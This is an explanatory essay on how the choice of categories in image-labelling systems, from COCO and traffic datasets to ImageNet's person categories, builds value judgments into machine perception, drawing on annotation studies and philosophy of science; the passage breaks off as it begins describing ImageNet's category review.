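# How the choice of categories builds value judgments into machine perception

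## How a fixed list of labels works in a perception system

Machine perception is the use of software to describe what images, video or other sensor data contain. Photo libraries use it to find pictures of dogs, carmakers use it to detect pedestrians, and police forces and transport operators use it to raise alerts from camera footage. In many of these systems, people write a list of categories in advance, and the software chooses its descriptions from that list. The list, together with the definitions of the categories and any hierarchy among them, is called the label set, or taxonomy. If a label set contains "car", "truck" and "bus", then however good the camera is, the system can output only those three words.

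Designers writing a label set have to make choices that the images alone can't determine. Some are matters of convenience, such as whether to count vans as trucks. Others depend on what the designers consider important or acceptable, such as whether people in wheelchairs need their own label or which behavior on a station platform deserves an alert. Philosophers call a judgment about what is important, good or acceptable a value judgment. People disagree about many such judgments. Once designers have built one into a label set, it affects every image the system processes, and the output usually doesn't show that anyone made a choice.

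### One image, from the label list to an action

A car's camera in a European city might record a tram when the label set for vehicles has "bus", "truck" and "car" but no "tram". *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports a real case of this gap. In its interviews with 20 experts on automated driving, the head of research at one supplier recalled using a taxonomy from the US that had no trams.

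People choose the list of labels long before the car takes a picture. This choice is unusually well documented for COCO, a collection of 328,000 labeled photographs. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, started with the categories of an earlier dataset and common words for visible objects, then asked several children aged 4 to 8 to name everything they could see indoors and outdoors. That gave 272 candidates. The ten co-authors scored each one from 1 to 5, considering how common it was, how useful for practical applications and how different from the rest. They kept 91, dropping categories for which they struggled to find more than 5,000 examples.

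This procedure was sensible, and its results are still in use. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, describe their YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time object detector in industry, and they evaluate its newest member on COCO. The procedure is also typical in that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most labeling schemes, according to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a paper on participatory labeling. More people take part in the car industry. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, report from the same group of experts that carmakers and their suppliers typically define labeling rules together with annotators and domain specialists, though one interviewee called it "mostly an ad hoc process".

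Annotators attach labels to example images, following written instructions. For COCO they were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Asking 91 yes-or-no questions about every image would have cost too much, so Lin and colleagues sorted the categories into 11 groups. A worker first answered whether the picture contained, for example, any animal. If it did, the worker dragged an icon for the specific category, such as "dog" or "cat", onto one of the animals. Eight workers saw each image, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it. This stage alone took about 20,000 hours of work. Later stages checked for false positives, and workers also marked every instance and traced its outline. An annotator who reaches the tram can't add a category for it, and can only pick the nearest label, probably "bus", or leave the tram unlabeled.

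Engineers then train a model on the labeled pictures, adjusting its internal numbers until it usually gives its highest score to the label the annotators chose. The annotators' labels usually serve as the right answers in the test too, so if they labeled trams "bus", a model that does the same can be marked correct.

Other people often handle the last two steps. The vendor or the customer sets a threshold, the score an output must reach before anything happens. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms but fewer misses, so the choice depends on which mistake the chooser considers worse. The organization that runs the system decides what an output leads to, such as a car braking, a guard getting an alert, or a photo dropping out of a search. In the case of the tram labeled "bus", planning software might allow for a lane change that a tram cannot make.

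### Why the model always picks something

A model that must assign every input to one of the categories in its training data is a closed-set classifier. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, lay out the usual path through one. A neural network converts the image into a set of numerical features, then into one raw score for each known category, and finally into probabilities over those categories. A function called softmax does the last conversion:

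$$p_j = \frac{e^{x_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{x_i}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the raw score for label $j$, $n$ is the number of labels, and $e$ is a constant equal to about 2.718. Raising $e$ to the power of each score makes every value positive, even when the score is negative. Dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 100%.

Suppose the tram frame scores 2.0 for "bus", 1.0 for "truck" and 0.5 for "car". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which sum to 11.76. Dividing each by that sum gives about 63%, 23% and 14%. A second picture resembles all three vehicles much less, so each of its scores is 5 points lower.

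| Label | First picture: score | First picture: probability | Second picture: score | Second picture: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 2.0 | 63% | −3.0 | 63% |
| Truck | 1.0 | 23% | −4.0 | 23% |
| Car | 0.5 | 14% | −4.5 | 14% |

Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the percentages unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by $e^{-5}$, and that factor cancels between the top and bottom of the formula. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) sets out that this holds for any number. Common software uses this property to subtract the largest score from all of them before computing the exponentials, because large scores would otherwise produce numbers too big for the computer to store.

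The percentages are shares of a fixed total, so they don't show the overall level of the scores, which might have revealed a poor match. "Bus, 63%" only compares "bus" with the other two labels, and there is no output for "none of these". With three labels, the top share can never fall below one third. A threshold of 60% would help only partly, because it would hold back a picture whose scores were evenly split but pass both pictures in the table.

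Engineers can work around this by adding a rule for rejecting unknown inputs or by using one of the newer detectors that accept labels as text at the time of use; later sections cover both. Some systems also score each label separately instead of dividing a fixed total among the labels, and a detector that draws boxes around objects can draw none. Such systems might give a tram no label instead of calling it a bus, but then anyone reading the output could not tell the tram from an empty stretch of road.

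### Five places where a judgment can enter

Since nothing outside the list can come out of such a system, it matters how the list divides things up. Designers can build a judgment into it through:

- what they distinguish: a coffee shop lists a latte and a flat white as two drinks;
- what they merge: a household recycling bin takes paper, tins and plastic bottles together;
- what they leave out: a restaurant's allergy form has boxes for nuts and milk but none for sesame;
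- which word they use: a landlord writes "damage" where the tenant would write "wear";
- which category is the default, meaning the one an item gets when the evidence does not settle the matter: a teacher marks a child absent unless the child answers.

Some of these choices seem uncontroversial given a project's purpose. Lin and colleagues noted that the same animal could count as a "mammal", a "dog" or a "German shepherd", and they chose "dog" because that is the word people commonly use. They left out sky, street and grass because these have no clear boundaries and the project was about locating separate objects.

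Merging categories can be harmless for one purpose and become harmful when the purpose changes. Public datasets for traffic research sort road users into broad groups such as pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks, according to *PMMA* (2026), which introduces a dataset of people using mobility aids. Few existing datasets separate out people with wheelchairs, walkers or canes. This hardly matters for counting foot traffic, but it matters a great deal for checking whether a car detects wheelchair users, who are a small fraction of road users and more vulnerable than most. A detector could miss half of them while its overall score for pedestrians barely changed, and a tester could not discover this from the labels alone. The new dataset, with nine categories and more than 28,000 labeled images, shows that the gap can be fixed when someone decides the distinction is worth the expense of labeling.

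### Instructions and the people who follow them

Wording and defaults are easiest to see in the instructions that annotators receive. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied them between 2019 and 2021 on three online work platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. They collected 210 instruction documents and carried out 55 interviews with workers, managers and "requesters", the clients who order the labels. (The French word in the title is Michel Foucault's term for a network of talk, practices and objects through which power operates.)

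Miceli and Posada's main finding was that requesters' assumptions became instructions. "Foreign language" meant any language other than English, and the examples for "mail truck" showed only US Postal Service vehicles. In a facial recognition task, workers had to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous". They could use "Ambiguous" only if they couldn't identify the person's race, so a definite racial label was the expected answer. Many of the Latin American workers told the researchers that the scheme made no sense to them because it followed a US idea of race.

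A task on gender offered "Male", "Female" and "Other", but "Other" was for boxes with no face in them, so workers had no label for a face they could not place as male or female. In a task on street scenes, the first instructions put people sitting on the ground or on a bench under "pedestrian". An update added "pedestrian lying down" for people lying on benches and for people lying or sitting on the ground. The requester had apparently not thought at first about people who sleep in the street, and the update wrongly labeled people sitting on the ground as lying down.

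Workers had little room to push back. Their instructions included warnings that poor answers would lead to a ban and no pay, and an answer counted as accurate if it matched what the requester believed. One worker, Gonzalo, described a task on hateful posts in which a sentence about kicking out Latinos would not count as hateful, although a Latino reader would take it differently. Workers also had reasons besides fear to comply. Most at the Argentine company said they would defer to the client when unsure, because the client knew what the system was for. In one project, the client let them devise the vehicle labels themselves, in "neutral" Spanish, and they debated which names the client would find neutral.

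The study shows that such instructions existed and how workers dealt with them, but not how common they were, because Miceli and Posada found platform workers through online groups and personal referrals. Their account of motives is also partly inference. They interpret the list of races as an attempt to limit legal risk under US law, which is plausible but does not follow from the list alone.

More recent interviews by Saeeda and colleagues suggest that the problem persists in a somewhat different form. The usual complaint was less about a client's worldview than about meaning lost along the supply chain. Carmakers' requirements pass through several companies, and a researcher said they are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach annotators. A perception expert at a data-annotation company objected to guidelines 140 pages long. Long guidelines were not always clear, either. Annotators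 had to label "relevant" pedestrians without a strict definition of relevance, and Saeeda and colleagues mention doubt over whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Annotators often did not know what the labels were for, and some said they could do better work if they did.

The same interviews show some signs of improvement. Companies track versions of their guidelines, and one expert described tool developers, annotators and product owners meeting before finalizing the rules. But the interviewees were mostly engineers, researchers and quality specialists, so they are less reliable sources on how annotators experience the work. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, describes workers in poorer countries who still guess "what the requester wants" under threat of non-payment. Because the review gathers earlier studies, it is not new evidence that nothing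 has changed since 2022.

The usual quality check would not catch a bad category. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They found that teams judge a label mainly by whether several annotators give the same answer. But annotators can agree because they share a mistaken assumption or follow the same flawed instruction. Eight people labeling the tram with the American list may agree perfectly that it is a "bus".

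Disagreement between annotators is also an unreliable guide, because it has several possible causes. Harvey and colleagues distinguish four. Annotators may ignore the instructions, the instructions may not determine an answer, the image may not contain enough information, or the question may depend on the annotator's own values. Retraining helps when annotators have ignored the instructions, but when the instructions are at fault, somebody has to rewrite them or change the label set. Citing an earlier study, Harvey and colleagues note that managers often treat low agreement as carelessness anyway, and respond by rejecting the work and refusing to pay for it.

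## Deciding whether a label describes or judges

A label set for a station camera might include "person on the floor", "loitering" and "suspicious". A guard would see each one as a phrase with a score beside it, but they are different kinds of claim. Anyone with the footage can check whether a person is on the floor. "Loitering" usually implies something about why a person is standing there, which the footage may not show. Two guards could agree about everything a passenger did, and why, and still disagree about whether it was suspicious. Clearer instructions can resolve annotators' disagreements about what counts as the floor, but instructions about what is suspicious can only impose one side's values on the data.

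Several arguments from philosophy and sociology help distinguish labels that describe from labels that judge, though most of these arguments concern science or medicine. They support quite different conclusions, but people often combine them into the single claim that no category is neutral.

### Every category serves a purpose

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of how institutions classify diseases, races and nursing work, makes the broadest argument. It defines a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to do some kind of work, such as running a bureaucracy or producing knowledge. In an ideal system, the sorting would follow consistent principles and every item would fit exactly one box. Bowker and Star found no working system that meets these conditions. People who build classification systems have to compromise, and their compromises depend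 on what they need the system for.

The main example is the International Classification of Diseases, the list that health authorities use to record causes of death. British records for 1650 attributed 696 deaths to being "aged" and 9 to grief. By 1930 the international rules treated an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as homicide, so the category depended on a view about who was responsible. A statistical committee also had to define when life begins, and used the number of attempted breaths and the infant's weight. This made the figures comparable between countries without answering the moral question.

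Bowker and Star also argue that the history of a classification becomes hard to see when the classification succeeds. Once a category is part of forms and software, its users rarely come across the reasons for it, and often nobody has recorded them. Each category, they write, "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They add that this is inescapable and not in itself bad.

Bowker and Star's historical evidence is strong, but their conclusion that every category favors a point of view is too general to sort good labels from bad ones. It applies to both "bus" and "suspicious", so it doesn't help a designer decide whether "suspicious" is worse. A category's origin also doesn't show that it is inaccurate. Rival medical schools, insurers and civil servants all shaped the International Classification of Diseases, but a doctor who records a death from cholera can still be right. Bowker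 and Star's advice is more useful. They want classifications to keep a record of how people made them, so that later users can reopen a decision when its reasons no longer hold.

### People can change in response to a label

Categories for people have a further difficulty because classifying people can change them, as the philosopher Ian Hacking described in the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People*. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. At first their patients had two or three personalities each. Within a decade the average was 17, because therapists had come to expect more personalities and tried to draw them out. Experts then have to revise the classification to fit the changed people, and Hacking calls this cycle the looping effect.

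Hacking does not think that labels create everything they name. He accepts that there were no multiple personalities in 1955, but calls it "absolutely false" that there were no high-functioning autistic people in 1950. In 1950, though, high-functioning autism was not yet a way for people to understand themselves or deal with their families and employers.

Trams don't respond to being called buses, but a passenger who learns that standing still for ten minutes brings a guard may start walking up and down, and the camera will then miss some of the people it used to catch. This can happen only if people know about the label or feel its effects through the officials who act on it, so a category in a private photo archive would probably not change anyone's behavior.

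Looping also doesn't make a category false or turn it into a judgment. The body mass index is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters, and that calculation is still correct when people diet because of their score. Hacking's argument gives designers a reason to recheck categories for people from time to time, but no way to decide which categories to avoid.

### The cost of being wrong

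Philosophers of science have long disputed whether moral, social and political values may influence what a scientist accepts as true, or only "epistemic" values such as explanatory power. Matthew Brown, in *For Values in Science*, reports a near consensus among specialists that science cannot and should not be free of moral and social values, although some philosophers still publish defenses of the value-free ideal. At least three arguments from this dispute also apply to label sets. One locates the value judgment in how much evidence to require, another in how to divide up the world, and a third in what the word means.

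Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk.

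A short calculation shows how the cost of mistakes sets the standard of evidence. Suppose a camera system gives a probability $p$ that a passenger has collapsed. Sending a guard to someone who is fine has a cost $F$, and failing to send one to someone who has collapsed has a cost $M$. Sending the guard has the lower expected cost when $(1-p)F < pM$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If missing a collapse is 99 times as bad as a wasted walk, the guard should go whenever the probability of a collapse is above 1%. If it is only four times as bad, the guard should go only when the probability is above 20%. Collecting more images would not help determine which ratio is right.

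Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already considered this and replied that reporting a probability of $p$ means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, which raises the same problem. The reply is not very convincing, since a model can output 0.3 without anyone having considered how bad a mistake would be. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have never refuted Jeffrey. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's own argument but gives a new argument for his conclusion that applies to scientists who advise policymakers. A company that sends alerts to guards is arguably in a similar position, because it too has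 to turn uncertain results into something another person can act on.

Jeffrey's advice also comes too late if values have already shaped the data. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* shows how this can happen, using a study of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and in 1978 reported how many of the females had liver tumors. A pathologist reread the liver slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The three readings gave different counts. The seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they settled cases by majority vote.

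A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxins look safer than they are, while one who counts them all as cancer will make dioxins look more dangerous. Regulators relied heavily on this study, so undercounting cancers puts public health at risk, and overcounting them may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would not have solved the problem, because most of the borderline growths were in the livers of heavily dosed rats, which showed other damage that any expert would recognize.

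Annotators do much the same work as these pathologists. If their instructions are to mark a collapse whenever they are in doubt, the training labels reflect someone's view of which mistakes are worse. The model then learns to estimate how the annotators would mark a picture, so that view affects its probabilities before anyone sets a threshold.

Douglas limits the argument in two ways. When there is almost no chance of error, the consequences of error hardly matter. And values may affect only how much evidence a scientist demands, because wanting something to be true is never evidence for it. The argument has another limit for someone choosing labels, because inductive risk affects every uncertain label, including "person on the floor". Finding that risk does not show that the label itself expresses a judgment.

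### Equally accurate ways to divide the world

Values can also affect which question the evidence is supposed to answer. Ludwig (2015), in *Ontological Choices and the Value-Free Ideal*, asks how many tiger species San Diego Zoo would have if it kept Bengal and Sumatran tigers. Under the biological species concept, two populations belong to one species if they can produce fertile offspring of both sexes. These tigers can, so the zoo would have one species. It would have two under the phylogenetic concept, which defines a species as the smallest group that biologists can tell apart and that shares a line of descent. Neither answer involves a mistake about tigers. Ludwig calls the decision between them an ontological choice, meaning a choice between accounts of what kinds of things there are.

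Biologists often choose a species concept according to what they want to explain. The biological species concept separates mosquitoes that look alike, which helped to explain where malaria occurred in Europe, but it doesn't work for organisms that reproduce asexually. Ludwig argues that even this way of choosing reflects more than a desire for knowledge, because the mosquito example impresses people who care about human disease. Sometimes values influence the choice more directly. Biologists proposed recognizing the Alabama sturgeon, a rare river fish, as a separate species, which would have brought it legal protection. Industries along the river fought the proposal until a lawsuit in 2000 forced the government to protect the fish.

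Ludwig concludes from such cases that the truth of many scientific statements depends on values. That conclusion sounds more alarming than the examples justify. Values may influence which meaning of "species" a biologist adopts, but once the meaning is fixed, the count depends only on facts about the tigers. A biologist could also report both counts. Ludwig accepts that this sometimes works, but argues that scientists often have to choose an ontology before they can do any research.

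Engineers can't train a closed-set classifier until somebody has fixed the list of categories. A traffic dataset that merges wheelchair users with other pedestrians may be as free of errors as one that separates them. Designers can't avoid choosing categories, but they can write down each category's definition and the purpose it serves, so that a reader with a different purpose can see that the labels won't suit it.

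### Definitions that contain a judgment

Some words are harder for designers to handle because nobody can define them without deciding what is good, bad or acceptable. In LSE's *Value-Added Science*, Anna Alexandrova, a philosopher who studies research on well-being, calls an empirical claim "mixed" if at least one of its variables "presupposes a moral, prudential, or political value judgement". For example, data can count against the claim that commuting lowers well-being, but to collect the data, a researcher must first decide what it means for a life to go well.

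"Aggression on the platforms rose by 10%" is probably a mixed claim too. To count the incidents, someone has to decide whether to include hitting back at an attacker, play-fighting, or shoving through a crowd to reach a child. A biologist may have moral reasons for choosing a species concept, but a definition such as "able to produce fertile offspring" has no moral content. It is much less clear that a definition of aggression could ignore whether the force was justified or welcome and still be about aggression.

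An example in Hacking's essay shows how close descriptive and evaluative definitions can be. In 1903, American insurance bodies defined being overweight as weighing more than the average for insured people of the same age, height and sex, a comparison that anyone with the records can check. They defined obesity as "an excessive accumulation of body fat", which requires a view about how much is too much.

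Alexandrova argues in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* that scientists should develop principles for using mixed claims legitimately rather than try to eliminate them. If engineers try to avoid such claims by defining "aggression" as a fast arm movement within a meter of another person, the detector's output is factual, but only about those movements. Anyone who presents the results as figures on aggression still has to defend counting the movements as aggression, which involves a value judgment.

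### Can anyone separate the description from the judgment?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as cruelty, treachery and courage "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones such as good and wrong. Whether a thick concept applies depends on the facts, because some acts are cruel and others are not. A thick concept also guides action, because calling an act cruel normally gives people a reason not to do it.

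Whether a label's description can be separated from its judgment matters a great deal to a designer. Philosophers who think it can are called separabilists. On the simplest version of their view, "cruel" means something like "deliberately causes suffering", with disapproval added. If that is right, a camera system could look for the conduct and leave the disapproval to a person.

John McDowell doubted that the descriptive side of a thick concept such as cruelty determines by itself which cases the word covers. If it did, he argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), an outsider could learn to apply the word to new cases without knowing why the people who use it care. He saw no reason to think that this is generally possible. A cruel act can be a blow, a joke, an expensive gift or a long silence, and a dentist may cause more pain than any of them without being cruel. Only someone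 who understands what is bad about cruel acts can see what they have in common. Described in neutral terms, they form no pattern, a claim philosophers call the shapelessness thesis.

If the thesis is true, it seems to be a problem for a classifier trained on examples, which can learn only from patterns. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith used this point to argue against the thesis in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, it would be a mystery how they do this.

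Defenders of McDowell can answer that learners pick up the concerns behind the word along with the examples. Williams thought an observer could learn to predict how a community uses a thick concept without sharing its values, provided the observer could imagine the point of those values. A model trained on a great deal of human writing might do something similar, so shapelessness does not rule out a machine applying a thick concept well.

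Engineers can test a narrower consequence of the thesis. If the concept is shapeless, a detector built on a few visible features should do much worse on kinds of cases it has not seen. A detector that learned cruelty from footage of people hitting each other, for example, would not detect it in the long silence. A high score on pictures like the training ones proves little, because some pattern will separate almost any finite set of pictures into two groups.

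Separabilists have better replies than the simple formula. In *From Thick to Thin* (2009), Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that many thick concepts describe only a general type of feature, and that the evaluation determines which features of that type count. On this view, an act would be cruel if it is bad because of something about the suffering it causes, though the word doesn't specify what. An outsider who doesn't grasp the evaluation would then misapply the word, as McDowell predicts, even though description and evaluation remain separate parts of its meaning.

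Pekka Väyrynen goes further in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013), arguing that the evaluation is usually not part of a thick word's meaning at all. People who see nothing wrong with open displays of sexuality tend to avoid calling a show lewd, but they are also uneasy saying it isn't, since both remarks suggest that lewdness would be bad. Väyrynen takes this as a sign that speakers convey the disapproval by using the word, without asserting it. He also denies that shapelessness has much to do with values, because many words that evaluate nothing also depend on context and apply to things that share no simple pattern when described in other terms.

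This dispute remains open, but a designer does not have to wait for it to be settled. Elstein and Hurka would separate description from judgment in theory, but the descriptive part would be too general for a camera to detect. If Väyrynen is right, replacing a loaded word with a plain one might remove the unwanted disapproval from an alert, but someone would still have to find a visible sign for the system to detect.

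### Two meanings of "suspicious"

"Suspicious" is arguably a thick concept, and it is especially risky as a label because it can mean either that something tends to arouse suspicion or that it warrants suspicion.

Whether something tends to arouse suspicion is a fact about observers. A survey could establish it by showing a clip to 100 commuters and counting how many feel uneasy. A different hundred may give a different number, but nobody has to decide whether the unease is reasonable. A model trained on annotators' answers learns this meaning of "suspicious". If the annotators distrust teenagers in hoods, a model that flags such teenagers has learned its task correctly.

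To say that behavior warrants suspicion is to say that people would be right to suspect the person, which depends partly on statistics. Suppose 10,000 passengers use a station in a day and 10 of them plan to steal. Six of those 10 let three trains go by without boarding, as do 294 other passengers who are waiting for friends, lost or unwell. Of these 300 people, 2% plan to steal, compared with 0.1% of all passengers. Someone who lets three trains go by is therefore 20 times as likely as the average passenger to be planning theft, but 98% of the people who do so have no such plan.

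Whether 2% is enough depends on what happens next. It might justify a second look at the screen, but most people would probably say it does not justify a search. The answer also depends on how much weight to give the annoyance or fear of the 294 people, and on whether the same people are stopped every day. Better statistics would make the 2% figure more precise, but they would not settle these questions.

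The danger is that the label "suspicious" changes meaning between the annotators and the guard. Annotators mark clips that make them uneasy, and the model learns to predict their unease. The guard then takes the label as a reason to approach someone, even though no one has argued that the unease was justified.

### In defense of ordinary labels

It would be a mistake for designers to distrust labels in general, because some categories seem to follow divisions that exist whatever people want. Philosophers call these categories natural kinds. Gold is a standard example, since pieces of gold share many properties because of what they are made of, and would do so even if nobody had ever sorted metals. Ludwig's argument allows for such categories. He writes that some ontologies turn out to be far more fruitful than others, and that only research can show which, so choosing between them is not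 like choosing between "snow" and the German "Schnee". He rejects only the stronger idea that every subject has a single correct ontology. "Dog" and "cat" are reasonably safe labels by this standard, but "loitering" is not, because what counts as loitering varies with local rules and expectations.

A label can also be useful whatever its origin, and leaving people out of a classification can hurt them. Bowker and Star describe American nurses who listed 336 nursing tasks because hospital records had no place for their work. "I am not a bed!" one nurse told them, because hospitals included nursing in the price of the room. The list made the work visible, but Bowker and Star point out that it could also make nurses easier to monitor.

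The remaining defense is that harm comes from how people use a label. This seems right for descriptive labels, but it works less well for words that already recommend a response. One station might respond to "person on the floor" by calling an ambulance, and another by making anyone who sleeps there leave. Protecting people in the second station would require changing the response rather than the label. But a guard who hears that a passenger is "suspicious" has received an opinion about what to do, even if the written procedure leaves the decision open.

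### Five arguments about whether labels can be fixed

Critics of AI classification often don't make clear whether they object to bad labels or to labeling itself. In *Ethics and AI Classification*, published in the journal Kritike, Nahum Brown (2025) finds this ambiguity in Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* (2021), which includes a well-known attack on how the image dataset ImageNet labels people. He identifies five arguments in her chapter on classification. Three imply that the problems can be solved, and two imply that they can't.

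The most optimistic argument is that enough money, expertise and regular revision could produce a fair set of categories. Brown considers this practical, but objects that it depends on reality coming in clear, stable categories for the labels to match. A systemic argument is that bias in labels reflects bias in language, law and the distribution of wealth, so fair labels would require social change. Brown finds some support for this in Crawford's account of nineteenth-century skull measurement, but thinks Crawford sees the problem as even deeper.

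Brown's third argument is that people are not things. Immanuel Kant held that people are ends in themselves and that nobody may treat them merely as means. A system that labels people the way it labels furniture seems to ignore the difference between people and things. Designers could respond by not labeling people, or by giving them a say in how they are labeled. Brown considers the argument incomplete because it needs evidence that labeling reduces people to their usefulness, as well as a clear line between people and things, and animals already make that line hard to draw.

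The two pessimistic arguments reject classification more thoroughly. According to the argument from power, creating any category is an exercise of power, so adding more genders to a list of two would not solve the problem. Brown thinks Crawford defends this argument most emphatically, but not quite consistently. Michel Foucault, its main source, holds that power has no identifiable owner. But Crawford asks who gets to choose the categories, which suggests that changing who chooses would be a partial remedy.

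According to the argument from the "technical worldview", turning things into data strips them of context and reduces qualities to quantities, so more data can't fix the problem. Brown complains that Crawford often conflates this argument with the argument from power. One source for the technical-worldview argument is Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2021), which criticizes image datasets for being built as if concepts from "corn" to "kleptomaniacs" had an essence visible in pictures.

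Brown is mainly interpreting Crawford, and he doesn't try to prove which of the five arguments is right. For someone choosing labels, the two pessimistic arguments have the same weakness as Bowker and Star's general claim, because they count against "corn" as much as "kleptomaniac". Yet corn has a typical appearance, unlike a tendency to steal. A designer can ignore the general conclusion and use this difference to start developing a test for labels.

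### A test for any label

The test consists of three questions about what the label is supposed to mean.

- Could a person settle a dispute about it by looking at the footage with a written definition in hand? If so, the label is descriptive.
- Does it depend on something the camera can't see, such as an illness or an intention, which other evidence could reveal? If so, the label is a proxy: an observable sign stands in for the thing the designer wants to detect.
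- Could two people agree on all the facts, including the hidden ones, and still disagree about the label? If so, it is at least partly evaluative.

The questions apply to meanings, and one phrase can have several.

| Label | What it might mean | Kind | What would settle a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the floor | Someone is lying or sitting on the floor | Descriptive | The footage |
| Person on the floor | Someone has collapsed | Proxy | A medical check |
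| Loitering | Someone has stayed in a marked area for ten minutes | Descriptive | The footage and a clock |
| Loitering | Someone does not intend to travel | Proxy | A ticket, or asking the person |
| Loitering | Someone has no good reason to be there | Evaluative | A decision about who may use the station |
| Suspicious | Most passengers would feel uneasy | Proxy | A survey of passengers |
| Suspicious | A guard would be right to suspect this person | Evaluative | An argument about probabilities and costs |

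"Person on the floor" can be a descriptive label if the designer defines it carefully enough to handle a child playing, a worker fixing a tile and someone slumped on a step. This involves ordinary ontological choices, and inductive risk affects how annotators should treat unclear pictures, but the definition need not contain a judgment about anyone. The label becomes a proxy as soon as a guard takes it to mean that someone is ill, and the designer then has to find out how often people on the floor are ill.

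"Loitering" is harder because the word suggests all three of its meanings at once. A vendor can truthfully report that its system detects, with 95% accuracy, people who stay more than ten minutes. A customer may take this to mean that it detects people who have no business being there, which the figure does not support. Calling the label "stayed more than ten minutes" would prevent the misunderstanding without any technical change. The station's managers would still need a rule about who may wait there and for how long, and they would have to defend it to the people they tell to leave.

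Renaming helps less with "suspicious", because the label doesn't refer to any particular behavior. A designer could replace it with a list of specific signs, each of which would have to pass the test. Or the designer could keep the survey meaning and rename the label "likely to make passengers uneasy", but few stations would want to tell a passenger that a guard had stopped them for that reason.

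## Choosing categories for people: ImageNet, gender, race and emotion

A station with a handful of labels can test each one this way. But ImageNet, the image collection on which a generation of vision models trained, had 21,841 categories, which its builders took from WordNet, a database of English words. Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began compiling WordNet in 1985. It groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table.

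In 2009 the ImageNet team began downloading pictures for each set of synonyms from search engines, which at the time relied mostly on captions and tags. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then clicked on the pictures that showed what the synonyms described. This method works well for objects such as coffee tables, but many of the categories were for people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that 2,832 categories were kinds of people, and that they held about 8% of ImageNet's 14 million images.

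### Labels from a dictionary

Words like "snob" and "debtor" belong in a dictionary because people use them, but that doesn't mean a photograph can show whom they describe. *Excavating AI*, which first appeared online in September 2019, drew wide attention to ImageNet's use of such words as categories for images. ImageNet labelled a woman smiling in a bikini a "slattern", a child in sunglasses a "failure", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane a "snob". It also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors, a difference in rank that isn't visible in a person's face.

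By the test in the previous section, "debtor" is a proxy at best, because debt can be checked from a bank statement but not from a snapshot. "Failure" and "slattern" are evaluative. The hierarchy also contained value judgments. WordNet placed "hermaphrodite" below "bisexual" and "bisexual" below "sensualist", so ImageNet classified a physical condition under a sexual orientation, and that orientation under a fondness for pleasure.

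Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on the person categories alone and put it on a website called ImageNet Roulette, where visitors could upload a photo and see which label they got. The site demonstrated what the full label set would do if someone used it as designed, but it did not measure how ImageNet was typically used. Hardly anyone had used ImageNet that way, since the 1,000 categories in its well-known annual competition included only three kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players.

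Other datasets also took their categories from WordNet. Tiny Images, which MIT researchers created in 2006, used more than 53,000 nouns copied directly from it, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*. In *Large Datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found racial slurs among the categories in Tiny Images, with photographs of people attached. They also found that Tencent ML-Images, a dataset from the Chinese technology company, still had at least 315 of the person categories that ImageNet's curators had by then marked for removal, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy".

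MIT withdrew Tiny Images in the summer of 2020. Its creators apologized in a statement that The Next Web (2020) reproduced, and explained that the offensive categories came from an automated procedure that relied on WordNet's nouns. The collection had 80 million pictures, too many for people to look through, and at 32 by 32 pixels their contents would be hard to recognize. The creators decided to keep it offline permanently.

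### How the curators screened 2,832 categories

ImageNet's curators tried to repair their dataset instead. They had started work in 2018, a year before *Excavating AI* came out, and in January 2019 they disabled downloads of everything except the competition categories. Theirs is one of the few documented attempts to review a large label set for people, and its weaknesses are as informative as its results.

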